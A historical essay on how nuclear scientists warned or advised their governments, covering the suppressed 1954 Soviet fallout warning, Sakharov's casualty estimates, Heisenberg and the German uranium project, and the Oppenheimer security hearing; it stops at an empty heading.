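The scientists explained that fusion, the reaction behind the hydrogen bomb, let designers increase a bomb's power almost without limit. One existing bomb could destroy every house within 10 to 15 kilometres, and there was practically no defence. One or two such bombs had as much power as all the explosives used in the Second World War. That comparison was, if anything, cautious, since the wartime total was about 5 megatons according to another article in the same bulletin (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), and the hydrogen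 bomb the United States tested in the Pacific on 1 March 1954 yielded 15 megatons.

The rest of the warning concerned fallout, the radioactive material that an explosion throws into the air and later comes down with dust, rain and snow. If the nuclear powers used the bombs they already had, the scientists wrote, radiation would reach harmful levels over a significant part of the Earth's surface. Within a few years, they warned, the stockpiles would be large enough to make life impossible everywhere, and about a hundred hydrogen bombs would have the same effect. They called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy.

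The American test on 1 March had spread fallout over 7,000 square miles and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The draft mentions the boat and a second American explosion on 27 March, so the scientists must have finished writing in the last days of March. On 1 April Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for the nuclear industry, sent the article to Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Party. Copies went to Georgy Malenkov, the prime minister, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. Malyshev said he had helped write it.

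He also suggested that four other scientists sign it, including Abram Ioffe, all of them "well known abroad and not related to our field". This would have kept the bomb scientists' names secret, but readers could not have known that the warning came from people who built the weapons.

### Why the article attacked Eisenhower

The draft's title was "The Danger of Atomic War and President Eisenhower's Proposal". In December 1953 Eisenhower had presented his "Atoms for Peace" plan at the United Nations, under which the nuclear powers would put some of their uranium and plutonium into an international pool for peaceful use. The Soviet scientists replied that the plan would do nothing to reduce the danger of war, since nuclear power stations make plutonium and their operators learn how to produce more.

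They said, for example, that a 10,000-kilowatt power station would produce 130 to 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for dozens of bombs. This looks about ten times too high. A reactor of that period made roughly one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat, and a station of that size would have needed perhaps 50 megawatts of heat, which gives about 18 kilograms a year. Someone may have left a zero off the station's capacity. Even 18 kilograms would have been enough for two or three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, so the general objection was sound.

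The scientists may well have believed this criticism, but it was also useful to them. Moscow needed a reply to Eisenhower, and a minister could more safely forward an attack on American policy than a plea for disarmament. According to Smirnov and Zubok, Molotov included the physicists' arguments in the formal Soviet rejection of the plan that he gave the American secretary of state that spring. The government used only the criticism of American policy and left the passages about the end of life on Earth in its files.

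### Malenkov's speech and retreat

Malenkov had already said something similar in public, in an election speech on 12 March 1954: a new world war, fought with modern weapons, would mean the end of world civilization. TIME's *Facing the Facts*, published that month, observed that this was new to Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that another war would destroy only capitalism.

Smirnov and Zubok think Malyshev or Kurchatov had probably told Malenkov before his speech what the physicists were going to write. This is possible, but they cite no record of such a conversation, and the physicists finished their draft at least two weeks after the speech. Malenkov could have reached the same conclusion from foreign reports, since news that the American test had forced unplanned evacuations came out the day before he spoke.

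Khrushchev and Molotov sharply criticised Malenkov at a Central Committee meeting in April. By the end of the month he was saying in public that the Soviet Union would crush any atomic attack with the same weapons and that capitalism would collapse. The historian Siegelbaum points out in *Hydrogen Bomb* that this retreat did not repair the damage to his career.

The Central Committee voted to remove Malenkov as prime minister on 31 January 1955. In the transcript (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning*, 1955), Khrushchev complained that foreign communists had taken the remark about civilization for official policy. He also mentioned, without denying it, Malenkov's defence that his colleagues had looked at the speech beforehand. The leaders may therefore have seen nothing wrong with the remark until they wanted to use it against him.

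Molotov was more hostile to the idea itself. He said that communists who accepted that a war would end civilization as well as capitalism had their heads on the wrong part of their bodies, and that "no science" could justify such a statement. He also recalled that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a prominent communist, had written about "the destruction of humankind". The Soviet leaders had wondered whether to print this "gibberish" and finally did so to avoid embarrassing him. Soviet readers could therefore read the warning from Joliot-Curie, but the Soviet physicists' version remained secret.

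A week later Khrushchev explained the decision to Party members of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Uncorrected Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955) includes the Central Committee's resolution, which called Malenkov's statement "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". The stated reason was that people who expected everyone to die would stop resisting the imperialists. Khrushchev added that such talk demobilised people. He also said that the Party had always taught its members to "tell the bitter truth but tell it correctly".

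The remark about civilization was only one of many charges against Malenkov. The resolution also blamed him for the state of farming, his long alliance with Lavrenty Beria and his views on Germany, so he would probably have lost his post even without the remark.

No document shows who stopped the physicists' article. Smirnov and Zubok presume that Khrushchev, Molotov or both vetoed it, but the records of the April 1954 meeting were still closed when they wrote. Their presumption is reasonable, given what Khrushchev and Molotov said about Malenkov's much milder statement.

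### How much the leaders took in

Once Malenkov was gone, Khrushchev adopted much of his view. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, the Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, told Eisenhower that he favoured abolishing nuclear weapons and asked him to imagine the atmosphere after each side had dropped several hundred bombs. In 1956 the Party abandoned its doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok conclude that the physicists' warning achieved its purpose.

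The physicists do not deserve all the credit for alerting Soviet leaders to the danger, because the leaders had other ways to learn of it. Eisenhower and the head of the American atomic agency had described the dangers of hydrogen bombs to the press in March 1954, and Zhukov saw a nuclear explosion himself at Totskoye, in the southern Urals, that September. An aircraft dropped a 20-kiloton bomb, and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle at the site. Less than six months earlier, Kurchatov and his colleagues had told the government in writing that fallout poisoned the ground.

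### Would a hundred hydrogen bombs end life on Earth?

The claim about a hundred bombs was wrong, at least about radioactivity. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) reports that countries exploded nuclear weapons with a total yield of about 440 megatons in the atmosphere before the last atmospheric test in 1980. In 1961 and 1962 alone, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out 176 nuclear tests with a combined yield of 264 megatons.

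A hundred bombs as large as the American one of 1 March 1954 would total 1,500 megatons, a little over three times the yield of all those tests. United Nations estimates cited by von Hippel imply that the tests together will give an average person about 0.4 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation), much of it over thousands of years. Scaling that dose up gives about 1.3 rad for the hundred bombs. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, took the lethal dose to be about 600 rad.

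An average does not show the most contaminated places, and a war would produce more of them than tests in deserts and on remote islands did. If each of the hundred bombs contaminated 7,000 square miles, as the American one had, the affected areas would cover a little over 1% of the world's land. If those areas included cities and farmland, the bombs could ruin several countries. Scientists later recognised another danger, nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight. This could starve people far from any explosion, but the physicists of 1954 based their claim on radioactivity.

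So the warning overstated the risk, and state pressure doesn't explain this well, because the Party leaders wanted to hear the opposite. The physicists may have chosen a frightening number because they were writing propaganda against American policy, or because they wanted a ban. But it seems more likely that they believed the number and were wrong. Nobody has produced a private calculation by any of the four that gives a lower figure, and little was known in 1954 about worldwide fallout. People beyond the reach of Soviet officials also made similar claims. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race.

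### Sakharov's deaths per megaton

Sakharov, who designed hydrogen bombs, came to the subject through a deadly test on 22 November 1955, when the Soviet Union exploded a new 1.6-megaton bomb in Kazakhstan. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, on sakharov.space, reports that a dugout 36 kilometres away collapsed and suffocated a soldier, and that a ceiling 55 kilometres away fell on a girl and killed her.

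At the banquet that evening, Sakharov gave a toast, hoping that all their devices would explode as successfully as this one, but always over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the test's military director, answered with a dirty joke about an old man who prays to God to guide him and make him hard. His wife tells him to pray only for hardness, since she can do the guiding herself. Sakharov understood Nedelin to mean that scientists should make the weapons and let others decide how to use them. He wrote in his memoirs that he felt as if someone had lashed him with a whip.

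In 1957 Kurchatov suggested that Sakharov write about the radiation from "clean" hydrogen bombs. The American physicist Edward Teller was promising bombs that would get nearly all their energy from fusion and leave almost no fallout, and had used this promise to turn Eisenhower against a test ban. Sakharov's colleague Ovsei Leipunskii had already found the flaw. Fusion releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon with a half-life of about 5,700 years. Plants absorb the carbon-14, and people ingest it when they eat the plants.

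To find the dose, Sakharov used the carbon-14 that occurs naturally. Cosmic rays make it in the same way, and scientists had already measured both the supply of neutrons and the radioactivity that results. He could therefore work out how much radioactivity the neutrons from one megaton would add. He then estimated the harm:

| Step, for a one-megaton explosion | Sakharov's figure |
|---|---|
| Carbon-14 dose per person over thousands of years | 0.00075 roentgen (about the same number of rads) |
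| Average future population | 30 billion |
| Chance of hereditary disease per roentgen | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cases of hereditary disease | about 2,200 |
| Total after tripling for cancer and other illness | 6,600 |
| Total after adding radioactive strontium and caesium | about 10,000 |

The calculation assumes that even the smallest dose does harm in proportion to its size. Sakharov estimated that the tests by then totaled 50 megatons and put the number of victims at 500,000. According to von Hippel, the true total was already about 95 megatons, which would nearly double the number of victims.

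To estimate hereditary disease, Sakharov needed genetics, which Lysenko had driven out of Soviet universities. The two Soviet works on the subject that he cited, one of them by Nikolai Dubinin, were unpublished manuscripts. His third source was an article by Hermann Muller in a foreign journal.

The estimate has held up well, partly by luck. Von Hippel extended it to all 440 megatons and got about 3 million victims of carbon-14. Newer estimates of dose and risk gave between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Sakharov had overestimated the future population and underestimated the risk of cancer, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. No survey will confirm the number, because the extra illnesses are too few to detect among the far larger number of ordinary ones.

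By Sakharov's method, worldwide fallout from the hundred bombs in the 1954 article would have about 15 million victims, most of them in distant generations. That is far fewer than everyone on Earth, but he still thought a full thermonuclear war might expose all of humanity to a lethal dose.

### Khrushchev as editor and critic

This time the state published the warning. Sakharov's scientific paper came out in the journal *Atomic Energy* in the summer of 1958, and he also wrote a popular version. Kurchatov discussed the articles twice with Khrushchev, who approved them after small changes. Magazines for foreign readers published the popular version in several languages, but ordinary Soviet readers never saw it.

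The timing helps to explain Khrushchev's generosity. On 31 March 1958 he had announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing, and the United States refused to stop at once. An article on the victims of nuclear tests embarrassed the Americans. In one version, which survives as the Sakharov Center's *О радиоактивной опасности ядерных испытаний* (1958) ("On the radioactive danger of nuclear tests"), Sakharov used the American test of 1 March 1954 as his example of a deadly trail of fallout. Yet his scientific paper condemned continued testing by any country. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests on 30 September.

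After another pause in testing, Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume. Sakharov passed him a note. He appealed to Soviet interests, as the physicists had in 1954, and argued that new tests would help the Americans improve their weapons. He also asked whether testing would irreparably harm the disarmament talks. Over dinner, Khrushchev rebuked him for half an hour in front of his colleagues. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev said that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people, and that scientists should make bombs and leave politics to the specialists.

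Sakharov kept his post and that autumn led the work on the largest bomb ever exploded. He had its planned yield of 100 megatons halved to reduce the fallout. He estimated that the remaining 50 megatons would eventually harm half a million people.

Sakharov had more success when the leaders were looking for a solution to a problem. Test-ban negotiations had stalled because the two sides could not agree how many suspicious earth tremors foreign inspectors might investigate each year. He recommended banning tests everywhere except underground, and in 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty on those terms. By then, the Cuban Missile Crisis and worldwide protests against fallout had also given the governments strong reasons to agree.

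### Why the scientists could warn their rulers but not the public

The scientists could speak inside the government because it needed them. In 1948 Sakharov refused to join the Party and told a security general that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people, and nobody punished him. In December 1952 Alikhanov, Kikoin and nine other physicists wrote to Beria to defend relativity and quantum theory against a new ideological attack, and the purge they feared did not come.

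Stalin's death lowered the risk further. In October 1955, 297 scientists signed a letter to the Central Committee against Lysenko. Khrushchev was furious but took no action against them, and the letter stayed unpublished. Kurchatov was also harder to replace than Malenkov, who had made his remark about civilization in public.

Besides fear, scientists' belief in their work probably helps explain why such warnings came so late. In a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), Sakharov recalled that in the early years he and his colleagues never questioned the importance of their work. They wanted the country's sacrifices to have been worthwhile. Scientists who thought that way had little reason to look for arguments against the bomb.

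The leaders decided separately whether to publish the warning, according to what they needed at the time. In 1954 Khrushchev and Molotov were fighting Malenkov and defending the doctrine that socialism would win any war. Later Khrushchev also wanted foreign governments to fear Soviet missiles. In June 1957 his ally Anastas Mikoyan boasted to the Central Committee that a threat to use them had decided the Suez crisis the year before. The Soviet government gained so much from its bombs that it had little reason to tell its citizens what the fallout might do to them.

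Secrecy weakened even the warnings that the state allowed. The American government had the journal *Atomic Energy* translated, but von Hippel found that Sakharov's paper in it attracted no public notice in the West, where hardly anyone had heard of Sakharov. A few months later Linus Pauling, an American chemist with a Nobel Prize, published a similar estimate in *Science* and could campaign on it under his own name.

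## Did German physicists understate what they could build?

German physicists studied uranium for Hitler's government throughout the Second World War but did not come close to building a bomb. Some of them said afterwards that they had not wanted to build one. If they told officials that a bomb was further off than they believed, this would be a rare case of scientists understating their capability to a state that could have killed them for it.

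Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938. Just before the war, the Army Ordnance Office, which developed the army's weapons, took over the research, and the scientists working on it became known as the Uranium Club. Their leading theorist was Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel Prize winner and a founder of quantum mechanics. The project was small. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, count fewer than a hundred staff in 22 institutes and a total cost of about 10 million marks, a thousandth of what the Americans spent.

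A bomb could use uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. It could also use plutonium made in a reactor, which the Germans called element 94. In either case, the designer needs to know the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

### Pressure and protection

Heisenberg knew what the state could do to him. In the late 1930s the Nazi physicist Johannes Stark attacked him as a "white Jew" for supporting relativity, and the SS investigated him for a year and interrogated him at its Berlin headquarters. David Cassidy, who introduces Heisenberg's *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, recounts that Heisenberg appealed directly to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, while his mother spoke to Himmler's mother. On 21 July 1938 Himmler promised Heisenberg protection in a letter.

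The Uranium Club also protected its members from military service, because the army classed them as indispensable, but this protection was not secure. In 1941 the army called up ten younger employees of the project's main laboratory in Berlin. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) recounts that the army also conscripted the theorist Paul Müller, who was dead by the spring of 1942. Müller had written one of the project's few papers on uranium as an explosive, and his conscription suggests that the government did not badly want a bomb.

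No powerful office defended the project. The army took it from the Reich Research Council in 1939 and handed it back in 1942, and the army's head of research, Erich Schumann, used to call it "atomic nonsense". Abraham Esau, who coordinated it for the Research Council, warned the scientists that if they talked too much about a bomb, they might spend the next two years behind barbed wire, and that they would be lost if they still had no bomb by then. The scientists therefore had reason to promise enough to keep their exemptions, but not so much that anyone would hold them to a date.

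### What the physicists told officials

In December 1939 Heisenberg reported to the army that the only way to make an explosive many times stronger than any in use was to enrich uranium until it was almost pure uranium-235. He did not say how much a bomb would need.

The German army's secret report of February 1942 put the critical mass at roughly 10 to 100 kilograms. An American committee had estimated 2 to 100 kilograms three months earlier, so the German figure was about as good as the one the American government was using. The origin of the German figure is uncertain. Popp and de Klerk found that the report's chapter on a uranium explosive cites none of the project's secret papers, and that nobody had done any work on plutonium, although the report's introduction praised its prospects.

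On 26 February 1942 Heisenberg told senior research officials in a lecture that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force", though very hard to obtain. He added that a reactor would produce element 94, which was very probably just as powerful and much easier to obtain, and that American researchers seemed to be putting great effort into enrichment. He gave no critical mass or date, but a scientist who wanted to hide the possibility of a bomb from the state would hardly have described both ways of making one.

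On 4 June he spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and a group of military commanders. According to the introduction to *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, in the online collection German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), the scientists said a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. Speer concluded that none would be ready during the war.

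Speer also offered to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones. These particle accelerators were then the only way to make the first traces of plutonium. Heisenberg declined, saying that Germany lacked experience with them. Popp and de Klerk call this nonsensical, since the German physicist Wolfgang Gentner had learned to use a cyclotron in California and had just got one running in occupied Paris. The refusal is good evidence that Heisenberg did not want a much larger project, but it doesn't show that he lied about how long a bomb would take.

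### The argument for deliberate restraint

Robert Jungk made the case for restraint famous in his 1956 book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*. Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), where he wrote that Heisenberg had not simply let the project die: "He killed it." The argument needs five premises:

1. The physicists understood how to make a bomb.
2. Germany could have made one during the war.
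3. The physicists did not want Hitler to have it.
4. They therefore made it sound harder than they believed it was.
5. Officials would otherwise have ordered one.

It is doubtful that Germany could have made a bomb. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) use the costs of the American project as a guide. The American plants for enriching uranium cost about 1.2 billion dollars, which they think put a uranium bomb out of Germany's reach. Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944, but only if it had begun a large programme by about mid-1940. So by June 1942, "not during this war" was probably the right answer, and Heisenberg could have given it sincerely.

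Officials probably would not have ordered a bomb even if the physicists had sounded keener. The historian Mark Walker argues that a new weapon had little priority while Germany was winning, and that the army wanted quick results once the war in Russia turned. In December 1941 the army was asking for projects that would produce results within nine months, and it began to give up the nuclear project half a year before Heisenberg met Speer. Walker thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's latest book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, accepts much of this but rejects Walker's suggestion that in mid-1942 the Allies understood bomb physics no better than Heisenberg did.

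Popp and de Klerk offer the most detailed recent case that the physicists held back. In 1940 the chemist Paul Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice for a reactor experiment. A recent calculation suggests that he needed 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide, but Heisenberg and Kurt Diebner, the army's physicist in charge, agreed to send him only 185 kilograms. Later Germany shipped home 370 tonnes of captured Belgian uranium oxide, but the project received none of it. Popp and de Klerk list twelve such peculiarities and argue that they cannot be a coincidence, because all of them caused delay.

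This inference is weak, because Popp and de Klerk were looking for missed opportunities, and a missed opportunity nearly always causes delay. A neglected project would produce much the same list. They have also since dropped one of the twelve items. In 2023 they found the decision against graphite reactors scientifically unconvincing, but in their 2026 paper with Reed they accept that it was correct, given the impurities in German graphite. The three conclude in that paper that "we will never know" whether the physicists were deliberately keeping their distance from the regime.

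Other critics deny that the physicists knew how to make a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the American mission that seized the German laboratories, concluded in 1947 that there had been no meaningful weapons programme, and he accused Heisenberg of not understanding bomb physics. Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg would certainly have made a bomb if he could, and that he misunderstood the critical mass throughout the war. Much of this dispute depends on what the physicists said in conversations that the British secretly recorded in August 1945.

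### The Farm Hall recordings

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded them. On 6 August the officer in charge told Hahn that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. Hahn felt personally responsible for the deaths and needed a good deal of alcohol to calm down. At dinner Heisenberg refused to believe the news and suggested that some "dilettante" had fooled the Americans.

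Heisenberg said he could imagine that the Allies had 10 tons of slightly enriched uranium, but not 10 tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that a bomb needed 50 kilograms and now said two tons. Heisenberg preferred not to commit himself. Later that night, after a BBC bulletin had removed all doubt that the Allies had an atomic bomb, he told Hahn that he had never worked out the amount needed, because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235.

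Heisenberg then tried to work out how much uranium a bomb would need. Each neutron splits a nucleus, which releases two more neutrons, so after 80 doublings about 10²⁴ nuclei have split, enough for a huge explosion. He supposed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions and sets off in a random direction each time. After 80 random steps, it is typically √80 × 6, or about 54, centimetres from its starting point. He therefore thought the bomb needed a ball of uranium with a radius of 54 centimetres, which he estimated would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy (1995) point out in *Bomb Apologetics* that a ball of that size would weigh 13 tons.

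A larger mistake than the arithmetic was the assumption that the ball had to be large enough to contain all 80 steps. Many neutrons can escape as long as each generation inside the ball is still larger than the one before, so a much smaller ball is enough. On 14 August Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture with a proper calculation and a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres, which gives a ball weighing about 19 kilograms.

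The recordings also show how the story of restraint began. On the first evening Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close colleague, said that the physicists had not built a bomb because they "didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn said he did not believe it. Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating uranium, called the claim absurd, saying it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of everyone. He recalled a meeting in September 1939 at which two senior physicists had said the thing must be done. Weizsäcker had told the army in 1940 that an element made in reactors might serve as an explosive. Max von Laue, who was interned with them but had done no work on fission, wrote in 1959 that the others had developed this version of events over meals and that he had heard nobody raise an ethical point.

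Heisenberg's remarks are more believable because they are less heroic. He said he had been convinced Germany could build a reactor, had never thought it would make a bomb, and was glad of it at the bottom of his heart. He also said that in the spring of 1942 the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Bagge said more bluntly that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, all the physicists would have had their heads cut off. Esau had given them much the same warning. Fear could therefore have stopped even a physicist who wanted a bomb from promising one.

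Heisenberg's accounts of what he had told officials about an American atomic bomb are hard to reconcile. On 6 August he said that about a year earlier someone from the Foreign Office had asked whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered no, "with complete conviction". The next day he said that an SS official had asked him in July 1944 whether the Americans could make an atomic bomb, and that he had called it absolutely possible. These may have been separate conversations, but he can hardly have believed both answers, so either he misled one of the officials or his memory was already unreliable.

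### Why the error matters

If Rose is right that Heisenberg thought during the war that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, Heisenberg had no reason to deceive Speer, because he would have called a bomb impossible in good faith. That would refute the claim that he deliberately held back.

Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, argued in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Heisenberg's ignorance of the critical mass shows he had not been working on a bomb, since he could have found it if he had tried. Gottstein, in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2016), adds that Heisenberg had "even refrained" from calculating a precise value, and was relieved that the 1942 decision spared him a choice between obeying an order to build a bomb and risking his life. Rudolf Peierls, who made the first realistic estimate with Otto Frisch in Britain in 1940, is less charitable.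 In a passage quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), he thought the Germans overestimated the difficulties because they never made a careful estimate.

Meyer and Schwarz try to show that Heisenberg understood critical mass from the start. In his 1939 report he imagined a neutron source inside a ball of uranium of radius *R* and compared *n′*, the number of neutrons that escape each second, with *n*, the number that the source emits:

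n′/n = 1 / cos(πR / 2R꜀)

The ball multiplies the neutrons by 1.4 at half the critical radius *R꜀* and by 6.4 at nine-tenths of it. At *R꜀* the ratio becomes infinite, so the reaction no longer needs the source. This is the right idea. Meyer and Schwarz say that Rose misread *n* as the neutrons produced in the uranium. They think the 54-centimetre ball was only a simple picture for Hahn, who was a chemist. But Heisenberg could have simplified the explanation without getting the mass wrong by several tons, and their theory doesn't explain why he told Hahn that he had never done the calculation. They do show that Heisenberg had the tools for it, as Bethe also thought.

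The army's figure of 10 to 100 kilograms is a problem for both sides. An estimate of several tons cannot be why the army gave up the project, because its own report contained a much lower one. Nor can anyone have hidden the critical mass from the army. Whoever supplied the figure, the state had it months before Speer asked about a bomb. If it was Heisenberg, he gave the state an accurate number that made a bomb look practical to carry. Perhaps he once made a rough guess of 50 kilograms, never needed it again, and improvised badly on the night of Hiroshima. That would explain Hahn's recollection, but no wartime calculation survives to confirm it.

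### Bohr's unsent letters

In September 1941 Heisenberg visited his former mentor Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen and talked to him about atomic bombs. Jungk's book printed parts of a letter in which Heisenberg described the meeting. The historian Gerald Holton, quoted in American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen*, notes that Jungk left out significant parts of the letter, and that Heisenberg had warned that his memory might deceive him.

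Bohr was upset by the book and drafted several replies but never sent one. His family had closed the papers until 2012 but released all eleven documents on 6 February 2002 (Aaserud, 2002, *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*). In one draft to Heisenberg, quoted by the Defense Media Network, Bohr wrote that he was "greatly amazed to see how much your memory has deceived you". As Bohr remembered it, Heisenberg was sure that Germany would win and had spent two years working on a bomb. According to Durrani (2002), in *New letters expose war-time secrets*, Bohr did not believe that the German physicists had tried to prevent one.

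The drafts make it unlikely that Bohr understood the visit as an offer of mutual restraint. They are weaker evidence of what Heisenberg intended, because Bohr wrote them at least fifteen years later. Gottstein (2002), in *New insights?*, considers the two men's accounts compatible. Heisenberg also had to speak carefully in an occupied city, and his conversation with Bohr doesn't show what he told the army.

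### What would prove intent

Each of the main explanations predicts that Speer would have heard the same thing:

| Explanation | What Heisenberg believed in June 1942 | What he told Speer |
|---|---|---|
| Understating capability | Germany could build a bomb in time | Not during this war |
| Honest error | A bomb needs tons of uranium-235 | Not during this war |
| Correct judgement of a low-priority project | A bomb needs much less, but German industry cannot produce it in time | Not during this war |

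Only a private record of what he believed at the time could distinguish between them. According to the Deutsches Museum's *Atomdokumente*, many scientists destroyed their papers before Allied troops arrived, and almost nothing survives from Heisenberg's group in Berlin. Paul Rosbaud, a well-connected science editor, told the Americans in 1945 that Heisenberg and others had written to colleagues abroad at the start of the war, promising to keep to basic research. Popp and de Klerk report that no such letter is among the surviving papers of one supposed recipient, the Dutch professor W. G. Burgers.

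In the spring of 1941 Fritz Reiche, a physicist who had just escaped from Berlin, brought colleagues in the United States a message from Fritz Houtermans, a physicist who worked on uranium in Berlin but outside the Uranium Club. Houtermans reported that Heisenberg was trying to delay Germany's uranium work because he feared what would happen if it succeeded. The message is evidence from the time that someone believed Heisenberg was holding back, but it is second-hand and dates from more than a year before the meeting with Speer.

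The most likely explanation is that the physicists correctly judged what their low-priority project could achieve, which fits both the army's figure and the cost of the American plants. Heisenberg probably told Speer the truth and was relieved that it was true. The pressure on him and his colleagues shows more clearly in the fact that they did not ask for a larger project, which would have brought more money and workers but also punishment if it failed.

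## American fallout research under the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States also needed its nuclear scientists, but it pressured them more gently than Stalin did. Scientists who displeased the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme from 1947 to 1975, risked their careers rather than prison. The commission granted the security clearances scientists needed to see weapons data, funded much of the country's radiation research through contracts, and decided which results stayed secret.

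The Commission had two conflicting jobs. It built and tested nuclear weapons and later promoted nuclear power, but it was also the main official judge of the hazards. Anyone on its payroll who found that fallout was hurting people had to report this to the agency that had produced the fallout. *Atomic Shield*, an official history by Hewlett and Duncan, explains that the wartime bomb project had treated biology as a support service for industrial safety. The Commission appointed its first director of biology and medicine only in October 1947.

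### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the Commission asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The committee's chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. On 30 October the committee reported that none of the eight members present endorsed the proposal (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced" and might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the bomb.

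These men had a motive to understate what could be built, but their technical section shows little sign of it. They gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The United States tested its first large hydrogen device three years later, using an idea that no one had thought of in 1949. In their separate statement, the six were more doubtful, saying it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon at all. The two estimates are compatible, but each passage emphasizes what supports its argument.

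The committee was also alarmed that the radioactivity from even a few such bombs might have global effects, and it asked the Commission to declassify enough information for a public statement. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the committee's full report stayed secret for more than twenty years. After it was released, the weapons physicist Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right.

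### What the 1954 hearing punished

In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Most of the charges concerned his ties to communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which officials had largely known about when they cleared him in 1947. The new charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

At a closed hearing the following spring, the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer about his secret advice. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces part of the exchange. Robb asked whether the 1949 statement had opposed only a crash programme, and Oppenheimer replied, "No. It opposed the program." Oppenheimer also had trouble defending his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. Glenn Seaborg, a committee member who missed the meeting, had written to him beforehand that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

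The hearing board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. It found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commissioners then voted four to one against him, a day before his consulting contract ran out. They based their decision on his associations and on "defects" of character, including lies he had told security officers in 1943. They said they were not punishing him for his advice. The American government annulled the decision in 2022.

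Two other signatories, Fermi and Rabi, had condemned the hydrogen bomb at least as strongly as Oppenheimer, yet both kept their clearances, and Rabi had already succeeded him as chairman of the committee. So a scientist did not lose his clearance for the advice alone. More likely, the advice made Oppenheimer's enemies want to remove him, and they were able to use his past to do it. The government could also do without him by 1954, because it already had a hydrogen bomb and other people who could improve it.

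Many scientists said that the hearing would frighten advisers into silence, but there is little harder evidence that it did. The mathematician Harold Shapiro published *Experiment in Annihilation* (1954), an attack on the Commission's account of the test of 1 March 1954, under a false name because he feared McCarthyism. His case is weak evidence of the hearing's effect on advisers, because he was an outside critic and the McCarthyist campaign against suspected communists was much wider than the hearing. Shapiro quoted the Commission's announcement that 264 people exposed to fallout in the Marshall Islands had suffered no burns. That announcement may have been honest when it was made, because fallout burns can take two weeks to appear. The Commission had much less excuse by 31 March, when its chairman, Lewis Strauss, described the victims as "well and happy".

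There is also evidence that scientists did not generally fall silent. Hans Bethe testified for Oppenheimer and in 1958 led a government panel on whether a ban on nuclear tests could work. President Eisenhower's science advisers supported a ban that year, against the Commission's wishes. They reported to the White House, so the hearing may have moved frank advice to a different office rather than ended it. A fair test would compare the Commission's secret advice on similar questions before and after 1954, allowing for changes in who gave it.

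### The dead sheep of 1953

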